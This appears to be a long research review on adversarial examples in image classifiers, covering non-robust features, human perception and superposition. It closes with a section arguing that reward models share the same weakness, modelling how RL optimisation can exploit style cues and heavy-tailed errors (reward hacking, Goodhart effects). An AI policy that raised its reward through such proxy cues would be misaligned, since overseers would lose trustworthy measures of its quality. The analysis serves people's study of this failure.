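The non-robust set makes this more likely. Each image is a normal photograph with a faint perturbation, and only the perturbation matches the label. Supervised training teaches a network to use the perturbation. Training without labels does not favour the perturbation over the much more prominent photograph, and the linear classifier can use only the information the network has kept. In the robustified set, the prominent content matches the label.

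Another experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem and gives better evidence. They started from random noise and altered it until a contrastive network's output resembled its output for a real photograph. Contrastive training on the altered noise gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised training gave only 18.7%, even though it had the labels and no photograph competed with the pattern. When they started from photographs, the figures were 41.8% and 22.2% respectively. Guessing would give 10%, so a supervised network can learn a little from contrastive features.

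The division between methods is also a matter of degree, and Li and colleagues call it "not absolute". In one test, an attack that raised the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. An attack that moved the network's internal representation of the image as far as possible lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Some of the poor transfer therefore came from details of the contrastive loss.

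The comparison with backdoors is weak. Normal photographs do not contain the attacker's mark, so a network that had learned only the mark would do no better than guessing on them. Networks trained on non-robust features do much better. Robust features also failed when Li and colleagues applied their standard to robustness. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the worst of the four methods had 0.23% accuracy after training on a robustified set. By this standard, CIFAR-10 would have no robust features either, or at least none that anyone has extracted.

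The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" is stronger than the paper's evidence supports. The fragile patterns that supervised networks use do predict labels, which is enough to explain why those networks are vulnerable. But models trained in other ways make little use of these patterns, so agreement between several supervised networks is weaker evidence of a general property of images than it first appears.

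### Medical images under corruption

A feature may also depend on the source of the data. Mouton and colleagues tested this on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. For each task, they used a standard network to build a random-target set with a limit of 4/255, then trained a second network on that set. On normal test images, the second network scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing gives 50%. These figures average accuracy over the classes, so common diagnoses do not dominate. They may slightly overstate what non-robust features contribute, because random targets can leak some robust information, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

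Mouton and colleagues then trained networks adversarially and compared them with standard ones, both on normal test images and on copies with noise, blur, altered contrast or compression. Two of the tasks showed large differences:

| Task | Training | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
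| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 points, and on most tasks it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The improvement does not prove that non-robust features caused the standard networks' failures, because adversarial training may change other things too. The networks trained on random-target sets are better evidence. Four of the five did only slightly better than guessing on corrupted images.

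The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained on non-robust features still did well on corrupted images. So a feature that a tiny targeted change can reverse may still survive untargeted changes like blur and noise.

The corruptions were artificial, and several, such as blur and compression, directly remove fine detail. Images from a different hospital or scanner might give a different result, and Mouton and colleagues recommend testing this. They also did not train any network on corrupted images, though doing so could have narrowed the gap. The earlier test with simulated fog showed that adversarial training does not help with every kind of shift.

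### Photographs that mislead without an attack

A useful feature can point to the wrong class even in an unaltered image, because it correlates imperfectly with the label. In the worked example, x₁ + 40x₂ mislabels about 0.5% of objects that x₁ alone would classify correctly. But it corrects the label for about 15.1% of objects, so using x₂ is much better on average.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained (robust) one on the unaltered photographs. Both networks were right about 66.1% of them, only the standard network was right about 10.0%, and only the robust network was right about 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this last group "jammed" because they believe that non-robust features misled the standard network. In their main comparisons, which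 covered three network designs, the jammed share ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the finest detail from the jammed photographs with a low-pass filter, and the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. On the photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the same filter reduced the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. They take the recovery on the jammed photographs as evidence that fine detail had caused the errors.

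Some recovery would be likely even if non-robust features played no part. The jammed group contains only photographs that the standard network got wrong, so the network's accuracy on them starts at zero and any change to the images can only raise it. Many of these errors may also have been close decisions. Two standard networks would disagree about some photographs too, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many, or how often filtering would correct those errors. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 4 to 5% is due to non-robust features.

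Their other tests suggest that most jammed cases depend on the exact picture and the exact network. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs out of the group and brought 873 others in. When two networks had different designs, usually less than 15% of the photographs jammed for at least one of them were jammed for both. Two random groups of the same size would overlap by about 2%, so the designs share some difficult photographs, but not many.

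Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse content of one that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave these combinations the jammed photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They infer that fine detail misleads a network only when it is aligned with the picture it came from. They may be right, but the other photographs contained strong evidence for their own classes, which could have outweighed the misleading detail.

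### Fragile parts of visible patterns

A fragile feature might respond to a statistical accident of the dataset that is unrelated to anything people can see. It might also respond to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a part helps predict the class because it belongs to the animal, but it may be small enough for an adversary to change and may look meaningless by itself.

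To separate these possibilities, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained networks on random-target and shifted-target sets, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images. If the networks had learned only accidents unrelated to visible patterns, they would have nothing to use in these images and should do no better than guessing. The shifted-target network should do even worse, because the visible content is misleading for it.

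On nine classes of ImageNet animals, the shifted-target network reached 21.8% to 24.4% accuracy, depending on how robust the filter was, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ImageNet result is good evidence that some fragile features are parts of visible patterns, while the CIFAR-10 result is too close to chance to add much. It also fits Crawford and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of the robustified set.

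The same study found that features with a little robustness are more widely shared between networks, so the most fragile features seem to be the most specific to one network. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt with another ordinary network, but 79.9% of those rebuilt with a network given light adversarial training (an L2 limit of 1/16). The comparison is not quite fair because images rebuilt with an ordinary network look more like the unrelated photographs they started from. But adversarial examples made for lightly trained networks also transferred better, especially when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label.

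### Whether people perceive the perturbations

If some fragile features are parts of visible patterns, people might respond to them too. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people are poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at detecting those of size 8/255. However, people can notice a change without finding that the image looks more like the attack's target.

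Elsayed and colleagues tested this second effect in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) by showing people perturbed images very briefly. In one condition, both available answers were wrong, and the perturbations still made people more likely to choose the target class. Perturbations that only made images harder to recognise would not have done this.

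Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In one experiment, participants saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like copy or, in other trials, the more truck-like one. With perturbations limited to 2/255, their choices agreed with the perturbations 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect among 389 participants. A neural network not used to make the perturbations agreed with them 85.3% of the time.

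Larger perturbations affected people more, but even at 16/255 people made few mistakes when they only had to name what a picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Their perturbations had to fool several networks at once, which favours shared features over adversarial bugs, so the results provide little evidence about whether people respond to bugs. Participants responded more strongly to perturbations from networks that rely more on shape, and these perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects.

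Experiments with more conspicuous images have given mixed results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to strange images, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. They suspected that people had guessed from superficial cues such as colour. This criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

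People are still less vulnerable than networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes that a convincing adversarial example for people must meet the same standard as one for a network. A small change to any image, such as a picture of bananas, would have to make a person see any class the attacker chose, such as a crocodile, and a preference of 52% falls far short of that.

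Adversarial perturbations may contain more recognisable content than people can see in any single one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that when the perturbations many networks produced for the same image were averaged, the result contained recognisable shapes, such as parts of a frog. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each network, so this finding fits the idea that the shared part of a perturbation has some connection with the visible class.

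A network that resists perturbations doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two adversarially trained classifiers to confidently choose different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

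The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because the average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%. The two classifiers compared on each picture always disagreed, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These pictures were deliberately difficult, but the gap shows that a classifier can be robust without being human-like.

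### Artefacts and patterns beyond human perception

A predictive pattern that people hardly respond to might be a real feature of the world that they cannot see, or a product of the network's own processing. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has focused too much on signal versus noise and has neglected artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and an instrument. A lens flare, for example, helps to predict where a light source is, but its shape depends partly on the lens.

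Artefacts can occur in human perception too. Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. The auras happened nowhere else during that period, so they perfectly predicted being in the forest, but they weren't a feature of the forest. Some non-robust features might similarly be products of how networks process images.

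But a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Buckner speculates that patterns too complex for people to grasp may help neural networks predict how proteins fold.

Buckner connects the problem to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations don't determine which description to extend to future emeralds. Nakkiran's artificial feature f′ poses the same problem, because it agrees with furriness on every stored photograph but reverses half a colour step away. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties.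 His reply is a reason to trust human judgements about familiar things, but it does not show that the patterns people miss are unreliable.

Researchers can detect artefacts by triangulation, which means studying the same question with many different methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is a test of this kind, and the features of supervised networks mostly fail it. A feature that fails may still be real, because some methods may be unable to detect it, just as an observer with only three kinds of colour receptor can miss real contrasts in a bird's plumage.

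Buckner also proposes intervention as a test. Treating the migraine would remove the aura but change nothing in the forest, which shows that the aura was not part of the forest. This test suits protein folding, where scientists can alter a molecule and see whether it folds differently. It is less helpful for photographs, because editing a cat's ears out of a picture does not change the cat, even though ears are surely a real feature of cats.

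Buckner thinks that whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on what we want to use it for. A film director, for example, may add lens flares on purpose. In medicine, a faint pattern that one scanner leaves in its images could be legitimate evidence for a classifier that will only receive images from that scanner, but it would cause errors if the hospital replaced the machine.

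## Superposition as an explanation inside the network

The definition of a useful non-robust feature does not specify how a network stores it. A rival account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts overlap and changing one interferes with others. Researchers who study superposition also call these concepts "features", but they mean directions in a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute), not functions of the input that correlate with a label. This section calls them "concepts" to avoid confusion.

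### How small overlaps add up

A layer with m units produces m numbers, which we can picture as a point h in m-dimensional space. In the usual model, each concept i has a direction v_i in that space, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength a_i with which the concept is present. A later layer reads concept j by taking the inner product of h with v_j. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

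$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the concept's own activation, and the sum is interference. Directions at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a space with m dimensions can contain at most m of them.

Suppose a layer represents "dog" and 100 other concepts as directions, and each of the other directions has an inner product of 0.1 or −0.1 with the "dog" direction. In an ordinary photograph without a dog, perhaps four of the other concepts are present at strength 1. They produce a false "dog" reading of at most 0.4, and usually less because some overlaps have opposite signs. If the network ignores readings below 0.5, this interference does no harm. An adversary instead changes the strength of all 100 concepts by 0.1, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the rest. Each change adds only 0.01 to the reading, but together they add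 1.0, as much as a real dog would.

Despite this risk, the network overlaps concepts because it then needs fewer dimensions. Without overlap, 101 concepts need 101 dimensions, but 51 are enough if every pair may overlap by about 0.1. On ordinary data, the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the extreme case of two concepts in a single dimension. As both become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover almost all the variation in each, while a purely linear readout can recover no more than half.

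How much an adversary gains from interference depends on how its changes are limited. Suppose it can change the concepts directly, each by up to 0.1. Changing "dog" alone moves the reading by 0.1, while changing all the concepts can move it by 1.1. If the changes instead have an L2 limit of 1, changing "dog" alone moves the reading by 1, and the best combination moves it by only about 1.41 (√2). The square of this L2 advantage, averaged over all the concepts, is at least the number of concepts per dimension, so the advantage grows as the layer becomes more crowded.

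### Toy networks with 100 concepts

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) tested this idea on tiny networks that are trained to compress a list of concept strengths and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to L2 attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of concepts per dimension. When concepts are rare, superposition is the best solution for such a network even with unlimited data, so more data would not help. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to speculate about how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

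Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea further. Their toy network compresses 100 concept strengths x into 20 hidden units and rebuilds them as x′:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column of W is one concept's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative b suppresses small false readings. Thirty of these networks were trained on data in which each concept was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and those trained on rarer concepts used more superposition. The attack changed x by an L2 distance of 10% of the average input's size, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where they stored concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

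This experiment changes superposition by changing the data, which also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this second change should bias the result against their hypothesis, because fewer units respond when concepts are rare. Adversarial training provides a check without this problem. On data of the same kind, it reduced the number of concepts per dimension and, in the pair of networks they compared most closely, halved the average overlap. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the concepts' arrangement matters as well as their number.

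Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different strengths. On each version they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each activation from a small number of them. With the number of directions fixed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as we would expect if those networks use less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation, but robust networks may have simpler activations because they ignore fine detail, whether or not their concepts overlap less.

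Adversarial images also activated more of the learned directions. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 on average and a PGD image activated 351, though a single-step attack raised the number only to 128. Interference would produce such an increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation.

Adversarial training may not always reduce superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of concepts per neuron in trained networks. The number fell under adversarial training when the task was complex or the network small, but it could rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. That estimate, too, depends on sparse autoencoders.

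### Predicting the attack from the arrangement

If interference causes adversarial examples, the overlaps between concepts should predict what a successful perturbation looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains separate evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, where m < k, and then computes a score for each class. Because the correct rule is known, they could recompute the true label after every perturbation and count only real mistakes.

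Let W_e be the matrix that compresses the input, and w_c the direction along which the network reads class c. The L2 perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

The attack changes each input number in proportion to how well that number's direction lines up with the difference between the directions for classes s and t. When the class directions are at right angles, this changes only the evidence for s and t. When they overlap, it also changes the evidence for other classes.

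PGD found almost exactly these perturbations. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbation and the formula's (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This match cannot show that overlap causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the match would be just as close without any overlap.

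Experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more convincing. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any limit tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as Stevinson and colleagues added classes. When they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

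Next they trained vision transformers, a common design for image recognition, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they used the overlaps to predict how the perturbation would affect classes other than its source and target, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

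The high correlations come from unusual networks. With 2 dimensions for ten classes, accuracy on normal images was only 58.7%, and almost any movement in so small a space affects several classes at once. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can also make a network use far fewer dimensions than it has. As the number in use fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A standard CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions for its ten classes and is still easy to attack, so overlap between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause in that network. ImageNet networks are more crowded. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so some of its class directions have to overlap.

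Even in a network with plenty of dimensions to represent its classes, concepts in earlier layers, such as textures and parts of objects, could interfere with each other. Researchers would have to identify those concepts to test this, and Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results.

### Dropping the fragile concepts

Adversarial training makes networks rely less on non-robust features, and in toy networks it also reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the first effect causes the second, because a network that discards non-robust features has fewer features to store, so fewer of them have to share dimensions.

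Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis and counted a concept as dropped if the length of its direction fell below 0.01. This threshold helps rule out that adversarial training only shrinks all the directions a little, which would also lower the usual measure of superposition. Over a middle range of sparsity, adversarially trained networks dropped more concepts than ordinary ones.

To find out which concepts each network dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 concepts by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust concepts at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

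The experiment's design makes this result hard to avoid. The 70 weak concepts account for only about 0.3% of the total squared signal, so dropping them adds very little reconstruction error. The adversary's budget is roughly five to eight times the strength of a weak concept when present, more than enough to erase or imitate it. The task also has no labels. The network only rebuilds its input, so the weak concepts are fragile but not useful for predicting a class. They are easy to shift, like x₂ in the earlier worked example, but x₂ was also the better predictor. Elimadi calls the construction an approximation and recommends testing the idea on real networks.

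### Two explanations of transfer

In the features account, a pattern is fragile because the allowed change is large compared with the pattern's own variation, regardless of how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the same concept can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

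Non-robust features and superposition can each make a network vulnerable without the other. In the earlier example, a network can store x₁ and x₂ without any overlap, and the most accurate classifier is still easy to fool. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the evidence for each class is sound, and adversarial examples appear only when the network has to compress it. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input.

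Both accounts predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks may share fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. They may also arrange their concepts in the same way, so that the same small, irrelevant changes add up to a false reading in each. The arrangements need to match only in the angles between directions, because rotating an entire arrangement leaves every inner product, and therefore the best attack, unchanged.

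Stevinson and colleagues tested the second route with seven classes in two dimensions. When concepts often occur together, networks tend to store them in directions that interfere less, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements. When evidence for the different classes was independent, separately trained networks arrived at different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the researchers made evidence for certain pairs of classes occur together, 33% transferred. When they linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

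Transfer alone therefore cannot show that a perturbation alters a feature of the data. Networks trained on the same photographs could share their interference, which complicates the measure used by Crawford and colleagues. They treat a perturbation's effect on separately trained networks as a sign that it uses a feature of the data. Interference would also explain some adversarial bugs, because when networks arrange their concepts differently, as in the 5% condition, a perturbation can exploit one network's interference without affecting the others.

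However, the 98% condition doesn't completely separate the two accounts. When neighbouring classes often occur together, evidence for one is also evidence about the other, so a perturbation that changes that evidence may be altering a cue that actually predicts the target. Testing whether a new network can learn something true from the perturbations would distinguish the accounts better.

### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

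A rival to the features account also has to explain why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis suggest, in one sentence and without an experiment, that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A circuit is a group of connected units that performs some task.

This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why perturbations look like noise. They describe the concepts under attack as "totally unrelated" to the actual targets, except that the two are in superposition. In the "dog" example, suppose a new network learns to label an image "dog" whenever 100 unrelated concepts have shifted slightly in certain directions. Real dogs don't shift those concepts, so this network should do no better than chance on ordinary photographs. The networks trained on the shifted-target set did far better than chance.

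Under an L2 limit, the best attack in the example puts half of its squared size into "dog" itself and spreads the other half over the other 100 concepts. A new network could learn to recognise real dogs from the "dog" half, which is faint but real evidence of a dog. Superposition would then explain why the attack works so well, but the new network would have learned from a real, fragile cue, as the features account holds.

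Superposition could explain more of this result if the new network arranged its concepts in the same way as the old one. The 100 small changes would then register as "dog" in the new network too, and the network would attach the label to a direction that real dogs also activate. This is possible, since much of the arrangement might come from the photographs rather than their labels, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it. Researchers could test it directly with the artificial task by removing the target's own evidence from each perturbation and checking whether a new network still learns the correct rule. For now, the features account explains this result much better.

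### Neurons with one main job

Researchers originally proposed superposition partly to explain why single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several findings from 2026 cast doubt on that observation. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons in language models add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse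 in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the directions from a sparse autoencoder do.

These results weaken one argument for superposition, but they don't rule out interference, because mixed neurons and overlapping directions are different things. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network can store its concepts at right angles and still have mixed neurons if the directions don't line up with single neurons. Directions can also overlap when neurons aren't mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that all the layers share. Two neurons with clear and separate jobs can have vectors that overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than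 128,000 vocabulary items from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those items cannot all be at right angles.

The neuron studies also concentrate on strong activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are among the highest or lowest 3%. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. An attack through interference would combine many weak activations in a way that ordinary text almost never does, so removing them from ordinary text is a poor test of whether an attacker could use them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but the number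 they needed still rose, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

Some evidence suggests that interference matters in language models. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the geometry of a model's concepts to predict which combinations of concepts will make it fail, without running the model on examples of them. But these combinations are meaningful situations that the model handles badly, not tiny changes to an input.

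Cammarata's findings about image networks are a more serious challenge, because most of the evidence about adversarial examples comes from them. InceptionV1 is an older image classifier whose last layer had seemed full of neurons that mixed arbitrary concepts. Cammarata retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and nearly every neuron in that layer became easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks' neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. The toy networks respond to a shortage of space by packing in more concepts, so if real image networks mostly merge related ones instead, the toy results may exaggerate the role of interference. Attacking the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 would help settle this. If the improved version is just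 as easy to fool, mixed neurons were not what made the original vulnerable.

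## The argument from image classifiers to reward models

The definition of a non-robust feature does not depend on images, so reward models may share the weakness of image classifiers. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences uses any cue that helps to predict them.
2. Some of these cues can change without any change in what people value.
3. An optimiser moves towards whatever raises the score most cheaply.
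4. So a reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons does not show that its score is safe to maximise.

An accurate score might also be safe to maximise, but we would need evidence beyond its accuracy to know.

### A reward model that learns two cues

The two measurements in the earlier worked example can describe a written response, with x₁ as its true quality and x₂ as a habit of style. Careful writers (y = +1) average higher on both than careless writers (y = −1), with the same means and noise as before. Suppose, for simplicity, that raters always prefer the careful writer's response. They are then wrong in the roughly 8% of pairs where the careful writer wrote the worse response.

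With enough pairs, a standard reward model learns the score 2(x₁ + 40x₂), because the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that the first is the careful writer's. This score ranks the preferred response higher in 99.9% of new pairs, compared with 92.1% for a score based on x₁ alone. Training for accurate prediction therefore puts a heavy weight on style. The factor of 2 only changes the scale, so we can drop it and use x₁ + 40x₂ as the score.

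The first premise needs a qualification, because a cue gains weight only if it adds information that the other cues lack. If raters had judged quality alone, and the reward model could measure quality as well as they do, x₂ would have added nothing and the best score would have been x₁. A cue like x₂ adds information when the model measures quality imperfectly, or when raters respond to something besides quality. For example, a reward model that cannot check a calculation may still give weight to whether the writer shows the working, because careful writers do.

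The training loss also does not constrain how an odd phrase affects the score if that phrase never appears in the training pairs. An optimiser could then exploit a quirk with no predictive value, like the adversarial bugs of image classifiers. The conclusion about accuracy would still hold, but for a different reason.

### Three ways to raise the same score

Suppose we start with the careful writer's responses and want a score 4.47 points above their average, which is two standard deviations.

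We could select responses that already score that high. Choosing the highest-scoring of about 27 responses has roughly this effect. Within this class, x₁ accounts for one fifth of the score's variance and x₂ for the rest, so x₁ contributes one fifth of the increase on average, rising by 0.89. Choosing the response with the highest x₁ instead would raise quality by 2, so selecting by the flawed score achieves 45% of the possible gain.

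An attacker who can edit the measurements directly would follow the gradient of the score, which is 40 times as steep in x₂ as in x₁. Gaining the same 4.47 points this way raises x₁ by only 0.003.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the probability of each response. If π_ref is the starting policy, β the weight of the penalty and r the score, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

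When the starting responses follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ_* and the score is aᵀx, this formula moves their mean by Σ_*a/β. The most accurate linear score has a = Σ_*⁻¹μ_*, so the covariances cancel and the mean moves by μ_*/β. The vector μ_* is (1, 0.1), the direction in which careful writers differ from careless ones. The policy therefore becomes a more extreme version of the careful writer, with gains in both quality and style. For the same 4.47 points, x₁ rises by 0.89, as it did under selection.

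| Method | Rise in x₁ | Rise in x₂ | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting natural responses | 0.89 | 0.089 | – |
| Editing every response along the gradient | 0.003 | 0.112 | 2.5 |
| KL-penalised policy | 0.89 | 0.089 | 2.0 |
| KL-penalised policy whose x₂ starts out ten times as variable | 0.011 | 0.112 | 0.025 |

The outcome depends on how the optimiser searches as well as on the feature. The KL penalty favours the good outcome only weakly. A policy that made the attacker's edit to every response would have a divergence of 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the policy that really improves. If style were much easier to learn than quality, the optimiser could end up near the worse policy.

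The last row shows what happens if the starting policy varies its style ten times as much as the writers did, while the reward model stays the same. The way to raise the score with the smallest KL penalty is then almost entirely through style. A KL penalty discourages the use of a cue only to the extent that the starting policy rarely varies it. Developers often reuse a reward model on a policy that did not write the reward model's training responses, and that policy can vary the cue more than the writers did.

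In all four rows x₁ rises at least slightly. Quality can fall only if there is a trade-off between it and the cue. If space is limited and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers x₁ by one point, the score rises by 3 while quality falls by 1. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of reversal, in which optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

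### Rare responses and uneven errors

The result for the KL-penalised policy assumes that scores are normally distributed, which makes extremely high scores very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that without this assumption, the outcome depends on the reward model's errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors quickly become very rare, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty weakens. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the starting model.

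For example, suppose the starting model produces a worthless response with a score of one million once in 10¹² tries. A policy that produces it once in 10,000 tries raises the average score by about 100. The other 99.99% of responses are unchanged, so average quality hardly changes, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.002. In the normal model, the same rise of 100 would require a divergence of 1,000 and raise x₁ by 20. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but warned that future sources of reward may not be.

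Errors can also be larger for some options than for others. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and our estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but if we choose the action with the highest one, we pick a bad action about nine times in ten. A reward model is probably least reliable on responses unlike its training data, so a wide search may favour those responses for the same reason.

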